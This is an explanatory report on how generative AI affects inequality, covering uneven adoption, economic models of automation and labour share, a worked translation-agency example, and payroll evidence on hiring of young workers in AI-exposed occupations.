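The experiments gave the tool to everybody in the treatment group, but in daily life people with higher incomes and more education use AI more. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) cites US Census data in which 77% of adults in households that earn $150,000 or more had used AI in the past two months, against 42% in households that earn under $25,000. So had 75% of people with a bachelor's degree, against 33% of people who had not finished high school. Stanford's *Younger, wealthier households are pulling ahead on AI’s benefits* (2026) describes the same pattern in home use. Households that used ChatGPT got through paperwork and study faster and had more free time.

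Work widens the divide in AI use. Groundwork Collaborative, an American advocacy group that campaigns on economic inequality, and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,533 US workers in June 2026. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 54% of white-collar workers use AI on the job at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers. Half of the workers who earn less than $50,000 and have no degree never use it at work. Another poll that Bailey cites found that more than 60% of high earners in the US and Britain use AI every day, compared with 16% of lower earners. A daily rate above 60% is hard to reconcile with Groundwork's monthly rate of 54%, so the exact levels are unreliable, but both polls show the same divide.

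Occupation explains only part of the difference. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked American workers which of the ten main tasks in their occupation they do and which they do with AI. Use is highest in management, business, finance and computing and lowest in personal services and manual work. Clerical workers use AI less than forecasts of what AI can do suggest, perhaps because of privacy rules or weaker computer skills. But no task has more than 70% of its workers using AI, and in most occupations and tasks fewer than half do.

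Two people with the same job therefore often differ in how much they use AI, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to narrow the gap. Bick and colleagues also found that workers who use AI for one task tend to start using it for others. If the main obstacle is the effort of learning to use it, training could help, and the gap may shrink on its own as people gain experience.

For now, unequal use of AI can outweigh the equalising effect in the experiments. In the Census figures, 75% of graduates and 33% of people who did not finish high school used AI. If the more and less educated groups in Argentina used AI at those rates, and each user gained as much as Cruces and colleagues estimate, their average scores would be 1.17 and 0.41. The gap would be 0.76, wider than the 0.55 without AI. About half of the less educated group would have to use AI to keep the gap from growing. This calculation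 is only an illustration, because the Census groups do not match the Argentine ones and using AI once in two months is not the same as having it for every task.

In the Groundwork-Ipsos survey, 51% of workers said widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, while 6% said most or all of the benefits would go to workers. One in seven expected nobody to benefit. Among graduates, 46% thought AI would improve their own work, compared with 19% of people with a high-school education. These are forecasts, and the survey's sponsor takes a side in the debate, but graduates' higher expectations match their greater use of AI.

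People who use AI regularly at work mostly say that it helps. *Workers using AI are seeing major benefits* (Revell, 2026) describes how regular users in the American Job Quality Study said they worked faster and found creative solutions, though the gains were very uneven. Self-reports are a poor measure of productivity. In a 2025 trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people are probably no better at judging their own speed.

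### Free and paid versions

Free versions of chatbots usually limit use of the best models, but ordinary users seem to have lost little from this so far. Nearly all the paying customers in Egan and colleagues' card data are on plans of $30 a month or less. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey, a paid subscription raised the median value of AI by only $2.90 a month, while using AI for work raised it by $9.10. The people who pay are mostly younger and have higher incomes.

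Price could matter more for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to agents, their quality, and how many a person can run. Few people need two chatbots, but a business that can pay for a hundred agents can work on a hundred tasks at once. Agents may also work against each other. If a landlord's expensive agent negotiates a lease with a tenant's free one, the tenant may be worse off than if neither side had an agent.

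Sharp and colleagues also see ways for agents to reduce inequality. A free agent that fills in forms and claims benefits would mostly help poor people, for whom paperwork is a heavier burden. Basic agents may also become good enough for most purposes, so the best ones would add little. There is little evidence yet for either outcome, because few people had capable agents until recently.

### Why pay gaps need not shrink

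When AI helps a support agent solve 30% more problems, her employer does not have to pay her 30% more. It may shorten customers' waiting times, cut its prices or keep the money. She can demand a rise if rival employers would also pay for her new productivity, but much of that productivity comes from the software, which the company can also give to her replacement. Beginners therefore become easier to replace with other beginners as AI helps them more.

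The experiments also gave everybody the same task, as Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, whereas people in different jobs do different work. If AI makes lawyers and analysts much more productive and does little for cleaners and carers, the pay gap between occupations can widen even while the gap among lawyers narrows. Within a law firm, juniors draft memos and partners look after clients, so AI can do more of the juniors' work. Workers who are given an AI assistant in an experiment still have their jobs at the end, so the experiment cannot show whether their employers would have stopped hiring people like them.

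AI can also narrow pay gaps by lowering pay at the top. Satellite navigation let drivers who had never memorised London's streets compete with the black-cab drivers who had. If AI likewise lets more people do work that used to need long training, their pay may rise while the experts' pay falls. In their research, Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini predict that this effect would narrow pay gaps, and that AI's direct effect on productivity would widen them because it is larger in high-skill occupations. Which effect is larger will probably vary by occupation.

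The result may also change as AI improves. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that inequality often falls at first and then rises. Suppose workers spend an eight-hour day drafting and checking reports. A novice needs six hours to draft a report and two to check it, while an expert needs three and a half hours to draft it and half an hour to check it.

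| Reports a day | Novice | Expert | Expert's output compared with novice's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 times |
| AI lets anyone draft as fast as the expert | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 times |
| AI drafts instantly | 4.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 times |

The first AI system helps only the novice, who was slow at drafting. The second does all the drafting, so output depends on checking, which the expert does four times as fast. If the novice had checked as fast as the expert, the gap between them would have disappeared. The support agents and the adults in the Argentine experiment used systems much more like the first than the second, so their results are a poor guide to how better AI will change the gap.

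Even if pay did become more equal, incomes overall might not. Leigh argues that AI could narrow the pay gap between junior and senior employees while widening the income gap between people who live on wages and people who own companies, because automation shifts part of production from labour to capital.

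## How automation divides income between workers and owners

Automation can raise a country's output and still lower its workers' pay. Average pay equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, which is the part of national income that workers receive. The rest goes to owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. If output per worker rises by 5% while the labour share falls from 60% to 54%, average pay falls by 5.5%.

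### The task model

Older growth models cannot explain such a fall. The standard version assumed a constant labour share, although the share had been falling in rich countries since the 1980s (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, *AI and jobs*, 2025). Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a model in which the share can change. They treat production as a set of tasks. Translating a contract, for example, takes drafting, checking legal terms, formatting and talking to the client. A firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

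When a machine becomes cheaper than a person at some task, people do a smaller share of the work and labour's share of income falls, which is called the displacement effect. There is also a productivity effect. The product costs less, so customers buy more of it or have money left for other things, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. New technology also creates new tasks, such as flying drones or developing apps. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls this the reinstatement effect, because it brings people back into production.

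In a simple version of the model, the formula for the labour share is:

labour share = n ÷ [n + (1 − n) × (m ÷ h)¹⁻ˢ]

Here n is the share of tasks that people do, m and h are the costs of a unit of work done by a machine and by a person, and s measures how easily one task can substitute for another. If s is 1, the labour share equals n, whatever the costs. In that case, if people do 60 of 100 equally important tasks and machines take over six of them, the labour share falls from 60% to 54%, and average pay rises only if output per worker grows by more than 11%. To restore the 60%, firms would have to create 15 new tasks for people.

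The cost of machine work affects the labour share if s is below 1, as on an assembly line, where extra welding does not make up for missing brakes. If people do 60% of the tasks and s is 0.5, halving the cost of machine work raises the labour share from 60% to 68%. Workers therefore gain when machines get better at tasks that machines already do. The labour share is at risk when machines take over more tasks.

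Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slower growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement of workers (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth. Johnson's burger chain, with its chatbot for drive-through orders, is a small example of the same problem.

### Who takes the saving at one agency

Suppose a translation agency employs 10 people at $50,000 a year each. It has no other costs and charges its clients $500,000 a year in total. It then buys an AI tool that costs $25,000 a year at the current output and lets six people do the same work. Its costs fall by 35%, to $325,000.

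The four people who leave lose a total of $200,000 a year. The tool's seller gets $25,000 of that, and any of four parties could take the remaining $175,000 saving.

| Who takes the saving | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | The agency keeps its prices | Profit of $175,000 a year |
| Clients | The agency cuts its prices by 35% | The same work costs $325,000 |
| Remaining staff | The agency raises their pay | About $79,000 each instead of $50,000 |
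| The tool's seller | The seller charges $200,000 for the tool | The agency's costs return to $500,000 |

As with other cost savings, clients will get most of this one if rival agencies buy the same tool. If only one company sells such a tool, it can charge nearly $200,000, because the agency would otherwise have to pay four more translators. The remaining staff can get a share if the agency would struggle to replace them or if they bargain together. In most cases, several of these parties will split the saving.

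### How many of the ten jobs survive

The number of jobs depends on how much more work clients order at a lower price. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the agency passes the whole saving on to clients, so its price falls by 35%, and the tool's cost rises in line with output. Six people now do what ten did, so the agency needs all ten only if it sells two-thirds more work. A 35% price cut brings in that much work if the elasticity is about 1.2.

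| Price elasticity | Work sold, compared with before | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 124% | 7.4 |
| 1.0 | 154% | 9.2 |
| 1.2 | 168% | 10.1 |
| 2.0 | 237% | 14.2 |

If the price elasticity of demand is 1, clients still spend $500,000, but about $38,000 of it now goes to the tool's seller and the rest pays for only 9.2 people.

If the owners or the seller keep half of the saving, the price falls by only 17.5%, and all ten jobs survive only if the elasticity of demand is about 2.7. Jobs are therefore safest when clients get the whole saving, which leaves nothing for a pay rise. If a union wins a large rise for the remaining six translators, the agency is less likely to take the other four back.

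This tool raises output per person by two-thirds, more than most tools that researchers have tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the usual gain in real workplaces at 15–30%. The elasticity must also describe the whole market, because one agency can grow by taking clients from its rivals, whose translators then lose their jobs.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market where firms hire both people and AI workers, and shows that AI's effect on unemployment depends heavily on the elasticity of demand. AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 points at 4 and 0.3 points at 8, although it did about a third of the work in every case. At the lowest elasticity, firms laid off about as many people as the total fall in employment, but most of those people found work again. Reduced hiring accounted for about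 three-fifths of the fall and layoffs for the rest.

Clients who save money on translation spend it on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite the economist James Bessen's work on where those jobs appear. As households get richer, they buy much more health care but not many more fridges, so employment grows in hospitals and shrinks in fridge factories. Total employment may recover even if few factory workers become nurses.

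### When layoffs shrink other firms' sales

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms will automate more than is good even for their owners, because laid-off workers buy less and each firm loses only a fraction of those sales. In their main illustration, AI does a $50,000 job for $15,000, a laid-off worker recovers 30% of her income from a new job or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on their own industry's products. Each layoff then saves the firm $35,000 and costs the industry $17,500 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that lays her off loses only $1,750 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $15,750.

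In the model, every firm has the same incentive to automate whatever its rivals do, so firms automate too much even when they foresee the problem. With very many firms, the industry automates at twice the rate that would maximize owners' total profit. A tax on each automated job equal to the loss it causes rival firms corrects this. Taxes on capital income and a universal basic income do not, because automating one more job stays just as profitable.

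The argument works best for an industry that sells mainly to its own workers, and few do. In the basic version, owners spend nothing on the industry's products and firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so lower spending lowers prices. Buyers gain from those lower prices, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count only profits and wages, so they overstate the loss to society. They also test versions in which owners spend some of their profits, new firms enter or wages adjust, and excess automation remains in all of them.

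### Why wealth can gain without any layoffs

*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) reaches a more general result. In its model, everyone who wants a job has one, but automation still widens inequality by raising the return to wealth, the yearly income people earn on what they own.

Automation increases the demand for machines and software, which people's savings must pay for. In the textbook model, households save more when the return on savings rises, and they continue until it falls back to its old level. By then the economy has much more capital, and workers have received the whole gain in higher wages. Moll and colleagues think that savings respond less readily, because heirs spend fortunes, businesses fail, and new savers have to start again from their wages. The return must therefore stay permanently higher to attract enough savings, and the fortunes of people who are already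 rich grow faster.

A gain in productivity has to go to somebody:

productivity gain = labour share × growth in wages + capital share × growth in the cost of capital

Suppose productivity rises by 2.5% and capital receives 34.5% of income. If the cost of using capital stays the same, wages rise by 3.8%. But an increase of only about one percentage point in the return to wealth is enough to raise that cost by 10%. In that case, owners of capital receive more than the entire gain and wages fall by more than 1%.

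Moll and colleagues estimated how the automation of routine jobs affected American incomes between 1980 and 2014. In their calculations, wages fell by 10% for workers a quarter of the way up the pay scale and rose by 7% for those near the top. Total incomes fell by 5–10% in the poorer half of the population and rose by 55% for the richest 0.1%. With the same automation and only the assumption about savings changed, the textbook model gives nearly every group a gain of 10–18%.

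There is some evidence for their assumption. They estimate that the return on the wealth of the richest Americans has risen by 0.5–2 percentage points since the 1980s, even though interest on safe assets fell. But they attribute the entire fall in the labour share to automation, and acknowledge that higher mark-ups or lower taxes on capital would have increased inequality at the top in the same way. They also assume that a machine does a task for about 30% less than a person, which is why 34 years of automation add only 2–2.5% to productivity. The agency's tool does $200,000 of work for $25,000, a saving of almost 90%. If AI saves that much on many tasks, the gain to divide will be larger and wages will be more likely to rise.

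### Workers who build AI and workers it replaces

Moll and colleagues treat machines as something people buy with their savings. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, instead treat AI as something workers make, and so divide workers into three groups. AI can replace translators, customer service staff and routine coders. Doctors, teachers and many managers work with AI but neither compete with it nor build it. Machine-learning engineers build it, and other firms want to hire them too.

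No firm will pay translators more than AI costs for the same work, so their pay falls with the price of AI. Engineers' pay rises throughout the economy because other employers have to match what AI developers offer. Doctors' pay rises in line with total output. The table applies the model's formulas to three groups of equal size and assumes that only engineers build AI. Each figure is set to 100 at the point where AI becomes good enough for firms to use.

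| | AI first used | AI twice as productive | AI four times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 104 | 116 |
| Pay of workers AI replaces | 100 | 69 | 46 |
| Pay of doctors and teachers | 100 | 104 | 116 |
| Pay of engineers | 100 | 139 | 186 |

When AI's productivity has doubled, the country is only 4% richer, but translators have lost almost a third of their pay. Retraining some of them as engineers raises their pay but leaves the gap between the two wages unchanged. A larger supply of engineers lowers engineers' pay, but it also lowers the price of AI, and translators' pay falls by the same proportion as that price. If translators and coders can also help build AI by training and checking it, their pay eventually stops falling and grows with output again.

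A tax on engineers can compensate the translators and still leave the engineers better off than before, because total output rises. Suppose the two groups are the same size and earned the same before AI. Keeping the translators' pay at its old level then takes a 25% tax on engineers when AI is four times as productive, but only 19% when it is 16 times as productive, because engineers' pay grows faster than the translators' losses. Splitting total output equally takes a tax of 37.5% in the first case and 47% in the second. As AI becomes more productive, a government that only wants to prevent losses can eventually lower the tax, while one that wants to share the gains equally must keep raising it.

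If a single company sells AI, it charges more and produces less than competing sellers would, which slows adoption. Translators then lose less pay and engineers gain less, but total output is lower and the seller keeps part of it as profit. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, taxing all of that profit would be enough to compensate the translators only once AI is about six times as productive as when firms began to use it. Until then, the government also has to tax engineers. Both groups of workers can do better if the government caps the price of AI at the competitive level and then redistributes, because there is more output to share. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton have modelled the related case of a country that imports its AI.

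Jackson and Kanik leave out new kinds of work and the cost of changing jobs, and they assume that taxes do not discourage engineers from working. AI developers spend heavily on chips and electricity as well as engineers, and Jackson and Kanik note that owners of any scarce input to AI would gain as engineers do in their model. If chips and power are scarcer than engineers, much of the gain will go to shareholders and landowners, and a tax on engineers' pay will not reach it.

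### The case that gains spread over time

Economists who expect broad gains accept most of these mechanisms but think the losses are temporary. In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) expects difficulties in the short and medium run and unprecedented prosperity in the long run. He compares AI with electricity, which benefited the industries that used it more than the electricity industry itself.

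The agency example shows how this could happen. The first agency to buy the tool keeps its old prices and takes the $175,000 as profit. Its rivals then buy the tool too, and competition lowers translation prices. Other developers copy the tool, so its seller cannot charge much for it. Clients who used to translate only their contracts start translating their manuals and websites. After some years, owners have lost most of their extra profit, and the gain has reached everyone who buys translations or buys products from firms that use them. A translator who lost her job also pays less for those products, but she saves far less than she lost in salary unless she finds other work at similar pay.

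A displaced worker's prospects depend on new tasks, and optimists have good historical evidence that these emerge. Most Americans now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, according to research summarised in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026). But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2024 study by David Autor and colleagues, which found that displacement had intensified over four decades and that new work had not always kept pace. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* also cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that one more industrial robot per thousand workers in the United States lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. These estimates compare places with more and fewer robots, so they capture local losses better than the nationwide benefits of cheaper goods.

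The long-run models also give little indication of how long the adjustment takes. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most of these models compare the economy before and after a change and skip the years between. The models assume that displaced workers find other work at once, perhaps for less pay. In reality, people spend months unemployed, lack the skills employers want or live far from the available jobs. A worker who is 55 when AI takes over her job may retire before the gains reach her. Early evidence on employment in occupations exposed to AI can show whether such losses have begun, but not whether new work will make up for them.

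Unlike earlier machines, AI could also do the new tasks. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which AI can do every kind of work and computing power grows without limit. People still earn wages, because replacing them takes computing power that could be used for something else. But no one can earn more than the value of the computing power needed to replace them, however rich the economy becomes. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before such AI existed, while the labour share would fall towards zero. For example, if total wages rose from $60 to $90 while output grew from $100 to $1,000, workers would earn 50% more, but the labour share would fall from 60% to 9%.

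In that result, workers gain on average, as the optimists expect, and almost all of the growth goes to the owners of computers, as the critics expect. Workers whose skills turn out to be cheap to replace could still earn less than they do now, unless they owned some of the computers or received part of the income from them. The result depends on a premise that goes well beyond current AI, and Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

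## Jobs and pay in occupations exposed to AI

Economists have begun to check these models against payroll and tax records. American employment has kept growing since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but employers have hired fewer young people in the occupations whose tasks AI does best. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused, partly because they measure exposure to AI in different ways.

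### How researchers score exposure

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. Most scores start from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. For the most widely used score, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues asked people and the model GPT-4 whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts in full if a chatbot alone could halve the time, and as half if the chatbot would also need special software, such as a program that searches a firm's files.

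Suppose a paralegal has 20 tasks. A chatbot alone could halve the time for six of them, and a chatbot with special software could do so for another eight. If the tasks that need software count half, the paralegal's exposure is (6 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 20, or 50%. It would be 30% if those tasks didn't count and 70% if they counted in full. Researchers then rank occupations by exposure and usually divide them into five groups.

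Newer scores use records of what people ask chatbots to do. Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks, and gives more weight to tasks people hand over to Claude than to tasks they do with it. Microsoft has built a similar score from use of its Copilot assistant. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics combined both with three older scores to sort 831 occupations into four groups. The most exposed group contains 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives, according to TechInformed.

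BLS warns that a high exposure score does not mean that an occupation will lose jobs or pay less, or even that employers will adopt AI. Faster work can reduce or increase employment, depending on how much more customers buy. The scores are also calculated as if tasks were independent of each other, although a lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time still has to wait for the other side to reply. The three older scores are based on AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier, before agents could carry out long software tasks. Economists can use the scores to decide where to look for gains and losses, but they need employment records to find out which occurred.

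### The Stanford payroll study

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They matched job titles to occupations and divided the occupations into fifths by Eloundou's score.

The economists found no economy-wide job loss. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. The table applies the economists' percentages to every 100 people of that age who had jobs in the sample in November 2022.

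| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | 57 | 51 | −11% |
| Three least exposed fifths | 43 | 47 | +10% |
| All occupations | 100 | 98 | −2% |

Employment in the exposed occupations stands at 89% of its 2022 level. If it had grown as fast as in other occupations, it would stand at 110%, so it is about 19% below where it would have been (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Only about half of that gap is jobs that existed in 2022 and have since disappeared. The rest is jobs that would have appeared at that rate of growth, and nobody can observe whether they would have. Experienced workers show no such gap, as employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations rose by about 10%.

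The gap for young workers has widened from 15% in July 2025. It comes from reduced hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. The people harmed are mostly applicants who were not hired, so layoff counts don't include them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data to separate occupations in which people hand tasks to Claude from those in which they work alongside it. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% more. The effect was smaller for older workers. Among people in their forties, employment was slightly higher in occupations where working alongside AI was more common. One explanation is that AI can reproduce the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job but not what older staff have learned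 from experience. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard shows a similar pattern in software development and customer service, where employment of young workers fell while employment of older workers grew.

### Doubts about the 19%

The three economists call their figures descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Their most serious doubt is about education, because exposed occupations employ more graduates. Without any adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18% relative to the least exposed fifth. When the economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved to 9%. When they also adjusted for interest rates and working from home, it was 8% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

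The better estimate depends on why education matters. If AI replaces what students learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. If school closures during the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, the adjustment correctly removes an effect that AI didn't cause. The economists treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

The gap also began to move before ChatGPT was released. The position of exposed occupations relative to others rose by about 13 percentage points in the pandemic and has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took exposed occupations below their 2018–19 position. The decline started too early for ChatGPT to have caused its onset, but it continued after late 2022, when a return to normal would have ended.

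National surveys show a smaller gap. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths is about 2% between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13% in the ADP sample. Both sources show similar gaps, of more than 20%, in professional, information and financial services. They differ on education, health and public administration, perhaps partly because of recent changes to the survey's weights. The ADP sample also contains few very small firms, so if young programmers have gone to start-ups instead of large companies, their jobs would appear as losses in the sample. The 19% figure therefore describes ADP's clients better than young Americans as a whole.

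In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new results, the economists report that their estimates became less stable when they accounted for each firm's overall hiring.

Government records support the direction of the result. In *You're (not) Hired*, Lee Tucker (2026) of the Census Bureau compared industries within each state. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. It stayed stable in less exposed industries. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is measured against a smaller workforce. At the same rate, a firm that hired 40 people a year when it had 100 young staff hires about 35 now that it has 88. Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT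 appeared, when few firms were using chatbots, which weakens the case that AI caused the drop. Some employers may have frozen hiring in anticipation of AI, or something else may have changed at about the same time.

### Other explanations for weak youth hiring

Whatever the cause, unemployment among new graduates rose 1.6 percentage points in three years, to 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research.

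Interest rates rose steeply from March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether either explained the 18% gap. Adjusting for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates left the gap unchanged, although the adjustment relies on data from before 2020 that mostly reflect factories and construction. Leaving out computer occupations made almost no difference, and leaving out technology firms made only a small difference.

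Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation for the fall in junior employment. Junior staff learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, so an employer whose staff work from home has a reason to hire people who already know the job. Using job advertisements and online professional profiles, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found in 2026 that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and falling junior employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, the gap shrank only from 18% to 15%. They also found slower employment growth for young people in exposed jobs that must be done in person, such as bank tellers and receptionists, which remote work can't explain. Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other, because firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt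 AI.

A general shortage of openings could produce a similar pattern. American employers have been hiring few people and dismissing few, which hardly affects people with jobs but shuts out people looking for their first. *Class of 2026*, from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute (EPI), attributes much of the weakness among graduates to this low hiring rate. In a companion analysis, EPI acknowledges that graduates work in more exposed occupations but finds that this does not seem to drive the weakness. Low hiring fits the timing well, but it explains less well why young workers in exposed occupations that need no degree have also fallen behind.

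The Economist reports that two economists at Google, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, found that job advertisements in exposed occupations had declined as much for senior as for junior positions, and that the decline began before ChatGPT. Google sells AI, but a study by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues, also reported by The Economist, likewise dates the deterioration of exposed jobs to before ChatGPT. In Ireland, a government expert group concluded that AI was not driving the fall in youth employment, according to The Irish Times' *Fall-off in youth employment not driven by AI, report concludes* (2026), although the four biggest accounting firms have cut their intake of graduates.

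None of these explanations accounts for all the evidence by itself. AI is the best explanation for the gap's growth after 2024 and for its link to tasks that people hand over to AI, but it is a poor explanation for anything that happened before 2023.

### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

If AI reduces the demand for young workers, employers who adopt it should cut back on them more than employers who don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026) tested this in Denmark, where firms can hire and fire about as easily as in the United States. Statistics Denmark helped them survey workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

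Chatbot users earned about 9% more than non-users where the employer encouraged chatbots and 4% more where it did not, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences to compare how each group's earnings changed after November 2022, and found no difference. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%, in either direction, on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. They also found no effect among daily users or among people who said they saved more than an hour a day.

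Employment of young people in several of these occupations fell in Denmark too, but workplaces' adoption of AI can explain only a small part of the fall. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in the share of young workers at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, relative to other workplaces. About 43% of workplaces encouraged them, so adoption could have lowered the overall share by at most about 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33). The share actually fell by about 0.6 points, from roughly 8%, so adoption explains less than a quarter of the fall.

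About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI wrote, compared with 8% of users elsewhere. These resemble the new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, though on a small scale so far. Most users said they spent the saved time on other work.

The Danish study is limited because its records end in December 2024, when most people still used AI as a chatbot that answers questions, not as an agent that finishes whole jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that, with the broadest set of controls, the American decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the drop before then. The Danish records therefore cover little of the period when AI seems most likely to have affected hiring.

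The second limit is what economists call the missing intercept. Suppose that firms which adopt AI cut their hiring of graduates by 10%, and that rivals which expect to adopt it next year do the same. Comparing the two groups would show no difference, although AI caused both cuts. Humlum and Vestergaard think such spillovers are small. In Denmark, the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings stayed stable at 20%, and 99.5% of people who did not use chatbots said AI had not affected their pay. These are good reasons to doubt a large effect on people who have jobs. They are weaker evidence about young people who were not hired, because those people don't answer surveys of workers and their lost hours would be a small part of the total.

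### What each comparison misses

Comparing occupations has a different weakness. Some young people who cannot find an exposed job take a less exposed one, so the comparison counts them twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other. In the ADP sample, exposed occupations lost about six of every 100 young workers while the others gained about four. If all four would otherwise have worked in exposed occupations, the true shortfall would be closer to 11% than 19%.

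*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France, compares both occupations and firms within France. Since late 2022, French employers have cut permanent hires of young people more in exposed occupations than in others. Yet total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. The American and Danish results therefore need not reflect a difference between the two countries, since the two types of comparison also give different results within France.

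*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) avoids the switching problem by scoring each college major by the occupations its graduates used to enter, then following later graduates into whatever work they found. In the Census Bureau's edition, graduates of the most exposed majors had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. This is the clearest estimate of the losses to the people concerned, but it cannot separate the effect of AI from other troubles that hit the same majors, such as the slump in technology hiring for computer science graduates.

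The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, measures how quickly the mix of occupations is changing across the American workforce. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people in threatened occupations should fall quickly. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reported broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Lab's June 2026 update, described in Kelly's *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (2026), again found no major unemployment from AI and a pace of change similar to that in the early years of the internet.

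Such a broad measure can miss a serious loss in a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11% fall in employment among the young workers in those occupations removes about 0.5% of all jobs, too little to stand out from the ordinary movement of people between occupations.

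| Comparison | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| More and less exposed occupations (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Young workers 19% behind by June 2026 | Other differences between occupations, and people who switch |
| Adopting and other workplaces (Humlum and Vestergaard) | No effect on earnings or hours above 2% by December 2024 | Effects that hit all workplaces alike |
| Graduates of more and less exposed majors (Orr and colleagues) | Employment 5 points lower and earnings 13% lower | Other shocks to the same majors |
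| Mix of occupations over time (Yale Budget Lab) | Change similar to the early internet years | Losses in small groups |

### Pay

Employers have so far adjusted hiring more than pay. In the ADP data, base pay has changed similarly in more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed at the same firm, those in exposed jobs got slightly smaller real pay rises, whatever their age. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations such as software, so the data would not show cuts to them.

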